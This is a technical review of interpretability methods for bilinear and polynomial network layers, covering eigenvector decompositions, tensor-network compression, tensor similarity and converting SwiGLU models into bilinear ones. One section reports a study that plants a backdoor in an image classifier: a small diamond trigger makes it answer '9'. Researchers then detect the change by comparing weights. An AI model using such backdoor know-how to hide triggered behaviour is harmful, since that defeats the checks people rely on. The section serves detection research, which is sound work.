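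Higher-order singular value decomposition takes the output directions from the weights, so it doesn't need SAEs. Pearce and colleagues demonstrated it only on MNIST, where they found the results no more interpretable than those for the ten digits. They expect it to be more useful for models with many outputs, but that remains to be shown.

Some dependence on data may be unavoidable. In another comment, Sharkey argues that if networks compute in superposition, we can't understand a network by itself and have to understand its behaviour on a dataset, because it may carry out different computations depending on which features are active. If he is right, the weights can give exact interactions between features, but researchers will still need data to learn which features occur and which occur together.

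### Bilinear autoencoders

Pearce and colleagues suggest applying dictionary learning to the bilinear tensor itself, which would remove the requirement that directions be orthogonal. A 2026 paper by some of the same researchers, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, takes a related approach, using bilinear layers to analyse the activations of Qwen 3.5, an existing language model. The bilinear weights belong to the autoencoder, so the results don't show whether a model's own bilinear layers are interpretable.

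A feature in a bilinear autoencoder is a quadratic function of the input with its own interaction matrix, unlike an ordinary SAE feature. The paper compares three versions. "Atomic" features each square a single projection, "composite" features combine a few squares from a shared list, and "quadratic" features can combine any number. The directions in the shared list need not be orthogonal.

Composite features address the problem of splitting. If a concept varies along two directions, as points on a circle do, one composite feature can cover both. A researcher can then interpret the small group of directions together instead of giving each eigenvector its own meaning. One composite feature responds to references to the United States, with separate clusters for the tokens in "U.S.". Another is positive for "for example" and "for instance" and negative for other uses of "for".

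Composite features reconstructed the activations better than atomic ones, and unrestricted quadratic features did better still. Five dimensions captured most composite features well. But the unrestricted features consistently had high rank, so the simpler structure appeared only when the autoencoder's design required it. Simple units may therefore not emerge by themselves.

The individual features were also unstable across autoencoders that differed only in how strongly they encouraged sparsity. Individual features agreed by 15% to 50%, while the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% at similar sparsity levels. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* concludes that researchers should worry less about which decomposition is true and more about which is interpretable. This aim is sensible, but it makes it harder to claim that any particular feature is part of the model. The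 paper leaves causal tests, in which researchers remove features and observe the effect, to future work.

Two of its arguments for quadratic features are less convincing. One is a theorem that they respond to far fewer inputs than linear features do. For random inputs of length 1 in 1,024 dimensions, (w·x)² exceeds ½ only about 10⁻⁵⁶ times as often as w·x does. But the comparison applies the same threshold to a number and to its square, and (w·x)² exceeds ½ only when w·x exceeds about 0.71 in absolute value. If the threshold for the square were ¼, the quadratic feature would respond to twice as many inputs as the linear one.

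The other argument is that a squared projection treats x and −x alike, which suits a concept stored along both directions of an axis. But it would merge different features stored in opposite directions, as they were in the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained. Bilinear autoencoders therefore have the same sign problem as bilinear hidden units, at least for atomic features.

### Comparing eigenvectors with hidden units and SAE features

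Pearce and colleagues show that some eigenvectors are interpretable, but not that eigenvectors are easier to interpret than hidden units or SAE features. Neither of their papers compares all three in one bilinear model. They say that finding a circuit like the one for negation would be harder in a conventional MLP, but they don't report trying.

The negation feature would be a good first test. Researchers could directly compute how much each of the layer's 2,048 hidden units contributes to it, rank the units, and count how many are needed to match the two eigenvectors' correlation of 0.76. If one or two are enough, the model already has a usable neuron for negation, but if it takes hundreds, the eigenvectors have found structure that the hidden basis obscures.

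A good fit alone would not show which units are more interpretable, though. A hidden unit's matrix has rank at most 2, so the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value will always approximate the full interaction matrix at least as well, as measured by squared differences between entries. This is true even if the eigenvectors don't mean anything. Researchers would also need to write descriptions of the hidden units, eigenvectors and SAE features, then test how well those descriptions predict activations on new text, including text where the unit or feature should be inactive.

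## Whether the closed form survives many layers, attention and normalisation

In deeper language models, Pearce and colleagues needed sparse autoencoders to supply meaningful input and output directions. A closed form for the whole network would make the autoencoders unnecessary, because it would relate the input tokens directly to the prediction. A stack of bilinear layers has an exact closed form, but it soon becomes too large to write down as layers are added, and it no longer holds when the network includes the attention and normalisation used in ordinary transformers.

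### How the degree grows

One bilinear layer computes a quadratic function of its input. A second layer multiplies these quadratics together, giving terms of degree 4, and L layers give terms of degree up to 2ᴸ. A bilinear stack with 32 layers, as many as Llama 3.1 8B has, could compute polynomials of degree 4.3 billion.

High degree can be useful. Suppose the first layer computes x₁x₂ while the residual stream still carries x₃. The second layer can multiply these to get x₁x₂x₃, a three-way conjunction that no single bilinear layer can compute. The residual stream also keeps lower-degree terms available. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, append a constant 1 to the input for the same purpose. Without it, every term in their networks would have degree 2ᴸ, whereas real problems often depend on lower-degree terms.

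The difficulty is the number of coefficients in the closed form. With 512 inputs and no biases, each output has 131,328 coefficients after one layer and about 2.9 billion after two. Two layers of the size that Pearce and colleagues trained have about 6.3 million weights, so the closed form for a single output has about 460 times as many coefficients as there are weights to explain.

### Working backwards from the output

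In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues extend their eigenvector method to deeper networks by repeating it:

1. Choose an output direction, such as the one for the digit 6, and find the eigenvectors of the last layer's interaction matrix.
2. Treat each eigenvector as an output direction of the layer below, and find the eigenvectors of the interaction matrix it gives there.
3. Continue down to the first layer, then use the embedding weights to turn its eigenvectors into input patterns.

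For two layers, the output is Σᵢ λᵢ(Σⱼ μᵢⱼ(eᵢⱼ·x)²)², where the λs are eigenvalues in the second layer and the μs and es are eigenvalues and eigenvectors in the first. This decomposition is exact and can be computed without data. It forms a tree in which two input patterns interact only in the layer where their branches meet.

Pearce and colleagues tried it on a two-layer MNIST classifier. For most digits, the second layer had one prominent positive eigenvalue and one prominent negative one. For the digit 6, the branch with the positive eigenvalue weighed sharp lines specific to a 6 against vague shapes unlike a 6, while the one with the negative eigenvalue weighed sharp lines unlike a 6 against vague 6-like shapes. Other digits showed the same pattern.

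They suggest that this helps the model reject near misses. A badly formed 5 that resembles a 6 would match the vague 6-like shapes in the negative branch, which count against a 6, but not the sharp lines in the positive branch. A real 6 would match the sharp lines strongly enough to outweigh the negative branch. They based this hypothesis on looking at the patterns and did not test it by intervening on the model.

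There may be a simpler description. Let p and n be the values of the positive and negative branches before the second layer squares them. If the two eigenvalues are equal and opposite, the branches together contribute a multiple of p² − n² = (p − n)(p + n). The first factor, p − n, is the evidence for a 6 minus the evidence against it, and the second, p + n, compares sharp strokes with vague ones. The model may therefore be scaling its evidence for a 6 by how clearly drawn the image is. Both accounts fit the same eigenvectors, so even in a two-layer network, a person still has to do some interpretation of the exact decomposition.

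The tree also grows exponentially with depth. Each direction has as many eigenvectors as the model has dimensions, so the number of input patterns for one output is the model's width raised to the power of its depth. A two-layer classifier of width 300 has 90,000 for each digit, and a six-layer stack of width 512 would have about 2 × 10¹⁶. Even after pruning to two eigenvectors at every branching point, a 32-layer stack would still have 4.3 billion patterns. Pearce and colleagues think the method is unlikely to be useful by itself for very large models or models with attention, though it may help researchers study how small MLP-only networks build features.

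### What softmax and normalisation break

Softmax attention exponentiates each score and divides the result by the total over all tokens, and neither operation is polynomial. Sharkey avoided this problem in his expansion of a one-layer transformer by leaving the attention patterns in the formula as coefficients. With eight heads, information can reach the MLP by nine routes, one direct and one through each head, so the bilinear layer multiplies 81 pairs of routes. Researchers can read the weights for each pair without data, but they have to run the model on a text to get the attention patterns that scale them.

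Sharkey leaves the formulas for two or more layers as "lengthy exercises for the reader". If we count routes in the same way, the formula for the second MLP layer of a model with eight heads per layer would include 656,100 pairs of routes, even with all the attention patterns held fixed.

Normalisation causes a different problem, because many transformers use RMSNorm, which no polynomial can reproduce. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so it turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into about (0.85, 1.13). A polynomial whose output stays the same whenever its input doubles must be constant. But deep bilinear stacks need some control over scale, since doubling the input to five layers with no residual stream or constant input multiplies the output by 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

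Softmax and normalisation prevent researchers from combining the layers of an ordinary transformer into one polynomial. Each bilinear layer is still an exact quadratic function of the normalised vector it receives, so the single-layer analyses still apply.

### Transformers made only of polynomials

*Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant* (Riggs, 2026) describes bilinear attention, a polynomial replacement for softmax attention in which each head has two sets of queries and keys. The head computes two scores for each pair of tokens and multiplies them, with no exponential or division. Each score multiplies the current token's vector by an earlier token's vector, so the two scores contribute four factors. The value vector adds a fifth, giving the output degree 5. A bilinear MLP layer after the attention doubles the degree to 10, and 32 such blocks could reach degree 10³².

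Suppose three earlier tokens have scores of 2, −1 and 0. Softmax gives them weights of 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11. Bilinear attention instead multiplies each score by a second score. If the second scores are 1, −2 and 3, the weights are 2, 2 and 0. The second token gets as much weight as the first because both of its scores are negative, which is the same sign problem that affects bilinear hidden units. However, each weight in bilinear attention depends on only two tokens. Under softmax, raising one token's score lowers the weights of all the others, so a researcher can't explain one weight without considering the rest.

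Riggs acknowledges that bilinear attention is less expressive than softmax attention. For a head with 128 coordinates, the matrix of attention weights has rank at most 128², or 16,384, however long the text is, whereas softmax has no such limit.

Several methods can replace normalisation. Dooms and colleagues divide by an average computed over training data. This average is constant after training, so it can be absorbed into a neighbouring matrix. In their language model, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues divide the final vectors of a whole sequence by one number, calculated from the first token's vector. This rescales every output in the sequence equally, so it never changes which word the model ranks highest.

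Riggs trained much larger models, with about 500 million parameters and a small loss in training efficiency, but kept RMSNorm and normalised the queries and keys. In a comment on the post, Riggs says that RMSNorm fits into the tensor framework but that the query and key normalisation does not, so a small part of the model falls outside it. By the scaling argument above, RMSNorm can't be an exact polynomial either. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained the language model that comes closest to being fully polynomial, but it has only 2.9 million parameters.

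### Compressing a stack without expanding it

The tree of eigenvectors is so large partly because it treats every branch separately, although all the branches pass through the same weights. Dooms and colleagues avoid this repetition by representing a deep bilinear network as a tensor network, a set of small tensors joined by sums over shared indices. When they unfold a three-layer network, the third layer takes input from two copies of the second, and each of those takes input from two copies of the first. Since the copies are identical, they can do a calculation once per layer instead of once per branch.

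Their algorithm has three steps:

- **Orthogonalisation.** Starting at the input, it splits each layer's weights into an orthonormal part and a remainder, then moves the remainder into the next layer. This puts all the directions between two layers on a common scale.
- **Diagonalisation.** Starting at the output, it finds the directions between each pair of layers that matter most to the tensor of the whole network.
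- **Truncation.** It removes the directions that matter least.

Single-layer eigenvectors change if an equivalent model stores one of its features at a different scale. The orthogonalisation step partly fixes this problem, because rescaling a hidden space no longer changes the result. The result still depends on the scale of the network's original inputs, but for an image those are pixels, which have a natural scale.

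The running time grows in proportion to depth and to the fourth power of width. At width 256, each layer takes roughly 4.3 billion operations, which is easy for a modern computer. Dooms and colleagues expect memory to be the main limit for wide models, because memory use grows with the cube of the width. At width 4,096, one layer's tensor would have 69 billion entries.

One test of the method used a three-layer classifier for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers that is harder to classify than MNIST. The classifier's accuracy was about 85%. Removing about 70% of its hidden dimensions did not reduce accuracy, and removing about 90% reduced it only slightly. A standard singular value decomposition of each layer by itself gave between 83 and 229 effective dimensions at the four boundaries between matrices, while the whole-network method gave between 2 and 13. Analysing the layers one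 at a time therefore missed most of the network's simplicity.

The first two layers were nearly linear. About 90% of the strength of their interactions involved the constant input, and multiplying a feature by a constant only rescales it. The last layer did most of the multiplication between features. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace its top eigenvector for each digit back through the earlier layers as if they were linear, and obtain a recognisable picture of the digit.

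This is encouraging because it shows that a network's maximum degree can greatly overstate its complexity. The three layers could have used terms of degree 8, but they mostly acted like one quadratic layer. However, the task hardly needed more than one layer. One layer reached 83.8% accuracy and three layers reached 85.4%, while a linear model reached only 23%. A network that depends on its depth may not act like a single quadratic layer.

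Even in this network, a few clear pictures did not fully explain its predictions. For one image of a 3 that looked like a 9, the feature with the largest positive effect supported 9, but the model answered 3 because many features with small negative effects counted against 9. Dooms and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and expect the interactions in deeper models to be harder to interpret fully.

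The method includes a bound on the error from truncation, but the amount of truncation it permits shrinks as depth increases. Guaranteeing a relative error of at most 10% in the whole tensor limits each cut to removing about one part in 1,500 of the squared norm in a three-layer network, and about one part in 860 billion in a 32-layer network. The bound also concerns the size of the tensor rather than the model's loss, which Dooms and colleagues leave for future work.

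### Comparing two networks from their weights

Researchers can use the same layer-by-layer approach to measure how similar two networks are. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues extend it to the tensors of whole networks. Two single layers have a tensor similarity of 1 exactly when one layer's function is a positive multiple of the other's. This follows from polarisation, which shows that each function corresponds to exactly one symmetric tensor.

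Two bilinear layers can be compared by summing over all pairs of hidden units, one from each layer. If the first unit has input weights w and v and the second has w′ and v′, their overlap is (w·w′)(v·v′) + (w·v′)(v·w′). The second term allows for swapping a unit's two projections. Each pair contributes its overlap multiplied by the two units' output weights.

The two toy negation layers show that this works across different hidden units. Layer A computes 4x₁x₂ with one unit, and layer B computes it with two. The calculation gives 16 for A with itself, B with itself and A with B, so their similarity is 16/√(16 × 16) = 1. The weight matrices can't be compared directly because they have different shapes. For deeper networks, the overlaps from one layer replace the ordinary dot products in the next, which avoids building the full tensor.

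Depth weakens the guarantee. Suppose two networks both output x₁x₂x₃x₄, but one first computes x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ while the other first computes x₁x₃ and x₂x₄. Their first-layer units have no overlap, so the layer-by-layer calculation gives a similarity of 0 even though the networks agree on every input. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say they symmetrise each layer separately because symmetrising the whole tensor would be intractable. A score of 1 still implies the same function up to scale, but a low score doesn't prove that two deep networks behave differently. The low score may still be useful to someone studying mechanisms, since the two networks reach the answer by different routes.

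### The planted backdoor

A weight-based comparison should be most useful when a model behaves differently only on inputs that nobody thinks to test. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested this with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when it sees a trigger. They trained a one-layer bilinear classifier normally on SVHN, then continued training after adding a small black diamond to the upper-right corner of 10% of the images and labelling those images "9". The backdoor worked on 96% of attempts, but accuracy on clean test images was 81%, so ordinary performance measures did not reveal it.

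They compared saved copies of the model from before and after the backdoor was introduced. Their separation score is the average similarity within each group minus the average similarity between the two groups, so a higher score means a clearer difference.

| What they compared | Separation score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole model | 0.24 |
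| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected the change better than the raw weights did, and it required no images. Restricting it to one output also pointed to the affected digit. An investigator wouldn't know in advance to look at "9", but she could calculate the score for all ten digits. If she already knew the trigger, testing the model on images with the diamond would work best.

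The method needs a trusted earlier copy of the model, so it couldn't find a backdoor that was there from the start. The classifier in the test also had only one bilinear layer, so the result shows the value of comparing functions instead of raw weights but provides little evidence about deeper models.

Two other experiments used a single bilinear layer. In one, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues taught a classifier the digits 0 to 4, added the others one at a time, and then removed the 9s from training. The part of the tensor for "9" became similar again to its state before the model had learned that digit. This did not happen when training continued on all ten digits. In the other, a model learned to add numbers modulo 113. Tensor similarity showed that the model kept reorganising after it had reached perfect accuracy on unseen sums.

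### The two-layer language model

The test on a deeper model used a two-layer language model with bilinear attention, trained on about 3.9 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. Each layer has degree 5, so the two together have degree 25. A full table of that order would have about 10⁶⁰ entries per output, even for one token's 256 coordinates plus a constant, so the calculation has to proceed layer by layer.

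Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared 101 copies of the model saved during training. Comparisons of outputs, internal activations and raw weights mostly separated the earliest copies from the rest. Tensor similarity showed several periods with sharp transitions between them. A separate measure of how well the model had learned common word sequences also kept changing through most of training, which suggests that the later differences are real.

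The model had no MLP layers, though, so this experiment doesn't show that the method gives useful results for a deep language model with bilinear MLPs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also didn't work out what changed at each transition. They acknowledge that their experiments demonstrate the method's ability to detect changes more thoroughly than its ability to attribute them to particular components.

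Tensor similarity is closely related to the average agreement between two networks' outputs on random, normally distributed inputs, which may differ from the inputs the networks receive in use. In a toy task, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared it with agreement on nine kinds of input. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight but 0.61 for the ninth, in which one of the four input numbers was always −10. Many weights then had no effect on the answer, but tensor similarity still included them. Real text fills only a small part of the space of possible inputs, so a language model may have many such weights. Including unusual inputs helps find backdoors but can also exaggerate differences that never matter in use.

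### From comparing functions to explaining them

A researcher can conclude from a separation score of 0.43 that the model's treatment of "9" has changed, but not that a black diamond caused the change. If the model had only one layer, she could subtract the old interaction matrix for "9" from the new one and plot the eigenvectors of the difference, which might reveal the diamond. In a deep network, the same approach would mean dealing with the enormous tree again.

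In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) divide the complexity of an explanation into two parts. The first is the length of a description of the model's components and how they connect, and the second is the difficulty of relating those components to ideas people already have. Simplifying the mathematics helps only if it reduces the first by more than it raises the second. They warn that "mathematical simplicity does not guarantee human understanding", and that nobody can follow all the interactions in an exponentially large diagram.

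The recursive eigendecomposition has far too many connections, although its components are very simple squared projections. The compression method of Dooms and colleagues reduces the number of directions, and in one small classifier the remaining directions were readable. Tensor similarity avoids complexity in both components and connections because it doesn't provide an explanation, but it could help check one. If a researcher proposed a simpler bilinear network as an account of a larger one, a similarity close to 1 would be evidence that the account holds even on inputs she had never tried.

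Gauderis and colleagues are optimistic that good decompositions exist. They cite a theorem that every efficiently computable function can be built from a manageable number of pieces, each depending on only a few variables. They also rely on a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable model. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds such a structure, or that researchers can recover it from the weights. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* notes that even finding the smallest number of simple products that make up a given tensor is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

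## Whether either view applies to SwiGLU models

Eigenvectors and exact closed forms require a layer with no activation function, but most large language models with published designs have SwiGLU layers. The Swish function in the gate restores an off state, which supporters of the first view value in ReLU neurons, but removes the exact quadratic formula that the second view depends on. Researchers who want that formula can train bilinear models from scratch, convert SwiGLU models into bilinear ones, or approximate SwiGLU layers without converting them. Little work exists on any of these options. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* mentions only "a handful of very recent works" that use multilinear structure to interpret language models.

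### Which layers current models use

*Prox* (2026), a paper on sparse activations in MLP layers, reports that SwiGLU is still the most widely adopted GLU variant and gives Mistral as a further example. Google's open Gemma models use a similar variant. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 has GeGLU layers, and *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma 3 uses an approximate form of GELU. The difference from SwiGLU matters little here, because Swish with β = 1.7 is almost the same function as GELU.

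Some open models, including DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2, divide their MLP layers into many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token through only a few. Each expert has its own gate, so the analysis below applies to one expert at a time.

Companies often don't publish the layer design of their closed models. Google's PaLM is an older exception. Pearce and colleagues' *Weight-based Decomposition* lists it among the models with a Swish gate. For most current closed models, outsiders can only guess that the MLP layers resemble those of open ones.

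### What the gate does to the quadratic formula

A SwiGLU hidden unit computes (w·x) Swish(v·x), where Swish(z) is z times sigmoid(βz). If β = 0, the sigmoid is ½ for every input, so Swish(z) = z/2 and the layer is bilinear, with a factor of ½ that P can absorb. As β increases, Swish gradually changes from a straight line into a gate. The table gives the value of Swish when the gate projection v·x is 4 and when it is −4.

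| β | Swish(4) | Swish(−4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (bilinear) | 2 | −2 |
| 0.1 | 2.39 | −1.61 |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | −0.48 |
| 1 (usual SwiGLU) | 3.93 | −0.07 |
| 1.7 (close to GELU) | 4.00 | −0.004 |

With β = 1, SwiGLU multiplies each product (w·x)(v·x) by an input-dependent factor, sigmoid(v·x). For example, a unit with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) computes x₁x₂ without the sigmoid, and its interaction matrix is [[0, ½], [½, 0]]. With the sigmoid, it computes x₁x₂ sigmoid(x₂).

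- At x = (1, 2), the sigmoid is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The matrix that gives this output is [[0, 0.44], [0.44, 0]].
- At x = (−1, −2), the sigmoid is 0.12 and the output is 0.24. The matrix is now [[0, 0.06], [0.06, 0]].

No fixed interaction matrix Q can reproduce a SwiGLU unit's different outputs for x and −x, because xᵀQx is the same for both. In a layer with many units, each unit has its own sigmoid, so a new input changes the units' relative weights. This can change the eigenvectors of the combined matrix as well as its eigenvalues.

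The two outputs add up to 2, which is what the ungated unit gives for either input. The sum matches the ungated output for every input because sigmoid(z) and sigmoid(−z) add up to 1. So if f is a SwiGLU layer without biases, f(x) + f(−x) equals the output of the bilinear layer with the same weights. We can therefore split the SwiGLU layer into half of that bilinear layer and a remainder that changes sign when x does. In the example, the bilinear half contributes 1 for both inputs, and the remainder contributes 0.76 for the first and −0.76 for the second.

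An interaction matrix computed from SwiGLU weights therefore exactly describes part of the layer. The remainder is close to ¼(w·x)(v·x)² for small gate values. This term multiplies three projections of the input, so testing features singly and in pairs is no longer enough to predict the layer's output.

On the first view, the gate improves on the bilinear layer because it restores a threshold on one side. When v·x is 5, the gate multiplies w·x by 4.97, and when v·x is −5, it multiplies w·x by only −0.03. A researcher can usually ignore a unit whose gate input is strongly negative. The threshold is soft, though, and the sign of an open unit's output still depends on w·x. The functional claim about privileged bases also nearly holds again, because an exact formula for the layer needs a separate sigmoid for each hidden unit. Methods that study neurons directly, such as those of Gerstner and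 Schütze, already work on these layers without changes to the model.

### Training bilinear models instead

If bilinear layers performed as well as SwiGLU layers, developers could switch to them. The oldest evidence is from Shazeer, who in 2020 compared models of equal size on filling in missing spans of text. After 524,288 training steps, the loss was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.648 with bilinear layers and 1.636 with SwiGLU. Removing the activation function from SwiGLU thus lost less than a third of its advantage over ReLU.

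The results on language-understanding tasks were noisier. On GLUE, a collection of such tasks, the bilinear model averaged 83.79, the ReLU model 83.80 and the SwiGLU model 84.36. On SQuAD, a question-answering test, the bilinear model had the most exact matches of any variant. Shazeer fine-tuned each model only once, and differences of this size are not much larger than the variation between runs.

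Pearce and colleagues repeated the comparison with six-layer models of about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. Given the same data, the bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU model 1.321. The SwiGLU model matched the bilinear model's final loss with 6% fewer passes through the data. Given the same training time, the losses were nearly equal, at 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.336 for the SwiGLU model, because the bilinear layers ran faster.

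Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that the equal-time result might change with a more efficient implementation that combines several operations into one step on the chip. In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, Abohwo and Mosen (2025) timed single layers and found that the bilinear layer took 12% less time than SwiGLU in their smallest configuration but only 2% less in their largest. If the saving in large models is closer to 2%, the equal-data comparison is the better guide.

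Abohwo and Mosen also trained four-layer TinyStories models of their own. These had only 128 dimensions and wrote barely coherent stories.

| Comparison | Bilinear loss | SwiGLU loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer, equal size and steps | 1.648 | 1.636 | 0.012 |
| Pearce and colleagues, equal data | 1.337 | 1.321 | 0.016 |
| Pearce and colleagues, equal time | 1.337 | 1.336 | 0.001 |
| Abohwo and Mosen, equal data | 1.907 | 1.904 | 0.002 |

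The losses in different rows are not comparable because the models used different data and vocabularies, but the gaps are all small. A gap of 0.016 means that the bilinear model's perplexity, roughly the number of likely next words in its predictions, is 1.6% higher.

The penalty was larger on images. Abohwo and Mosen's two-layer bilinear classifier identified pictures of clothing with 84.6% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the SwiGLU version. On handwritten digits the two were equally accurate, but the bilinear model's loss was nearly twice as high, so it assigned less probability to the correct answers.

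*Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant* reports the largest of these comparisons. Riggs trained four 500-million-parameter models, one for each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear MLP layers and softmax or bilinear attention, and measured how much training each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Switching to bilinear MLP layers made almost no difference. The model with both changes needed about 4% more data, mostly because of the change in attention.

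Riggs's own estimate for bilinear attention is wider, from 15% worse to 10% better than softmax, because bilinear attention had more parameters and softmax attention had better-optimised code. At the size of GPT-2 small, the variants with bilinear components did much worse. Riggs suspects this is because the training setup was tuned for ordinary transformers of that size, and warns against concluding that bilinear models improve faster with scale.

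Results from one model size can't show how the gap will change in models a hundred times larger, and Riggs left the study of scaling to future work. If the penalty were around 50%, Riggs doubts that developers would use these architectures for frontier models, but thinks smaller models for specific tasks could still be worthwhile where reliability matters more than breadth. For the MLP layer alone, current evidence suggests the change would reduce training efficiency by a few percent at most. That is a small loss if the weights become much easier to understand, but changing the architecture doesn't help explain SwiGLU models that people already use.

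### A gate designed to keep the eigenvectors

As a compromise, Abohwo and Mosen suggest replacing Swish with a function they call Signed Quadratic Shrink (SQS). The version they tested is roughly z/(1 + ½|z|), which is nearly linear close to zero and levels off for large inputs. They then compute eigenvectors from the weights, as Pearce and colleagues do for bilinear layers.

In classifiers for digits and clothing, the most important eigenvectors from SQS layers had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those from bilinear layers. The similarity was lower for less important eigenvectors but never dropped below 0.5. Of the five TinyStories models, the SQS model had the lowest final loss, at 1.902, but this was only slightly below SwiGLU's.

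SQS layers probably resemble bilinear ones because their gate gives outputs of equal size and opposite sign for z and −z, such as about 1 for z = 2 and about −1 for z = −2. Replacing x by −x therefore leaves each unit's output unchanged, as in a bilinear unit. An SQS unit also has no off state. But each product has an extra factor of about 1/(1 + ½|v·x|), which depends on the input, so the eigenvectors no longer describe the layer exactly. The design may be a good choice for someone who wants readable directions and slightly better performance and doesn't need an exact formula.

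### Converting a trained model

Since β connects the two kinds of layer, a developer can turn a trained SwiGLU model into a bilinear one by lowering β to zero and continuing training so that the other weights adapt. Pearce and colleagues tried this with TinyLlama-1.1B, which has 22 layers and had already been trained on 3 trillion tokens.

*Weight-based Decomposition* compares two schedules, one that sets β to zero immediately and one that lowers it steadily throughout the run. Both reached the same loss after about 105 million tokens. The paper also reports training one converted model for longer, and training the original model further without changing its gates.

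| Model | Extra training tokens | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2.559 |
| Converted | 105 million | 2.450 |
| Converted | 500 million | 2.354 |
| Original, trained further | 105 million | 2.294 |

The converted models' apparent advantage over the original comes only from extra training on the kind of text used in the test. TinyLlama's original training data came from a different mixture, which Pearce and colleagues call an oversight. The last row gives the fair comparison, with a gap of 0.06 after 500 million tokens. The converted model was still improving at that point, while the original had stopped improving after 105 million.

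In the later paper, Pearce and colleagues lowered β to zero over the first 120 million tokens, then trained for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a SwiGLU model trained further on the same data. They used a single GPU and tried only one schedule, so a better schedule might narrow the gap. The gap is three to four times as large as those Shazeer and Pearce and colleagues found between language models trained from scratch on equal amounts of data, which suggests that the model had not finished adapting. But 400 million tokens is only about 0.013% of what TinyLlama had already been trained on.

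Conversion is therefore a way to get a fairly large bilinear language model with little compute. But a small difference in loss can't show whether the converted model explains the original. For example, suppose a SwiGLU unit has w = v, and call the shared projection z. The unit computes z² sigmoid(z), which is 3.52 for z = 2 and 0.48 for z = −2. Setting β to zero changes both outputs to 2.

Further training could repair this by adding a constant to one factor, perhaps by reading it from a direction of the residual stream that hardly varies. The unit ½z(z + 1.52) again gives 3.52 and 0.48, matching the original on these two inputs. But at z = −4 the new unit gives 4.96, while the original gives 0.29. A researcher who studied the converted unit would find a squared term and a linear term where the original had a threshold. She would also mispredict the original model's behavior when z was strongly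 negative, and if such inputs were rare, the mismatch between the units would barely affect the loss.

Pearce and colleagues themselves warn that conversion may alter the model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably, and they think it is best to use the bilinear model as well as study it. A company that deployed the converted model would not need its circuits to match the original's.

Pearce and colleagues report only losses for the conversion, and a researcher who wants to use the converted model as a stand-in for the original would need more evidence than that. The hidden units keep their index numbers during conversion, so she could compare each unit's weights and activations before and after. She could also find a circuit in the converted model, remove the corresponding units from the original, and check whether the same behaviour disappears.

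Tensor similarity can't settle this question, because both networks it compares must be polynomial and the original SwiGLU model isn't. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that a good similarity measure should be independent of any dataset, unaffected by weight changes that leave the function the same, and practical to compute for large models. They say that no measure appears to have all three properties for contemporary networks. Researchers can use tensor similarity to compare two bilinear models converted from TinyLlama, but they need data to compare either with TinyLlama itself.

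### Polynomial approximations

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, leave the trained network unchanged and calculate the polynomial that approximates it with the smallest average squared error. They assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution with a given mean and covariance. The calculation usually requires integrals over many variables, but they prove that these reduce to integrals over one variable. The method therefore needs the weights and some summary statistics of the inputs, but no training. They derive it for ordinary MLPs and for gated layers.

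If a SwiGLU layer has no biases and its inputs have a mean of zero, the quadratic part of its best approximation is exactly half the output of the corresponding bilinear layer. The rest of the SwiGLU output changes sign with the input, so its product with any quadratic term averages to zero. Computing eigenvectors from the SwiGLU weights while ignoring Swish therefore gives the same directions as the full calculation. The best approximation also has a linear part, which reflects how far each gate is open on average.

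How well the approximation fits depends on how large the gate values are. For a single unit, suppose w·x and v·x are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. If v·x has a standard deviation of 1, the quadratic part accounts for 70% of the variance in the unit's output and the linear part for another 12%. If the standard deviation is 2, the shares are 57% and 21%. In both cases, the approximation misses about a fifth of the variance. A whole layer could do better or worse, since the errors of different units may cancel or add up.

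Belrose and Rigg tested their method on a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained on MNIST. At the end of training, the quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. A linear approximation also worked well early in training, but its error began to rise sharply between 500 and 1,000 steps, while the quadratic approximation's error stayed nearly constant. They interpret this as a phase in which the network learns mainly pairwise interactions.

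They also tested whether the original network relied on the input directions found in the linear approximation. They removed the ten most important directions from the test images, one after another. The network's accuracy fell below 50% after four removals and close to chance after all ten, although people could still read the digits. This is good evidence that an approximation can capture features that affect the original network's answers.

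However, MNIST is a favourable case. Belrose and Rigg chose it partly because a mixture of normal distributions, one for each digit, describes the images so well that people struggle to tell samples from the mixture apart from real images. Even then, calculating a quadratic fit exactly for that mixture took too much computation, so they calculated the fit for a simpler distribution and improved it by ordinary training.

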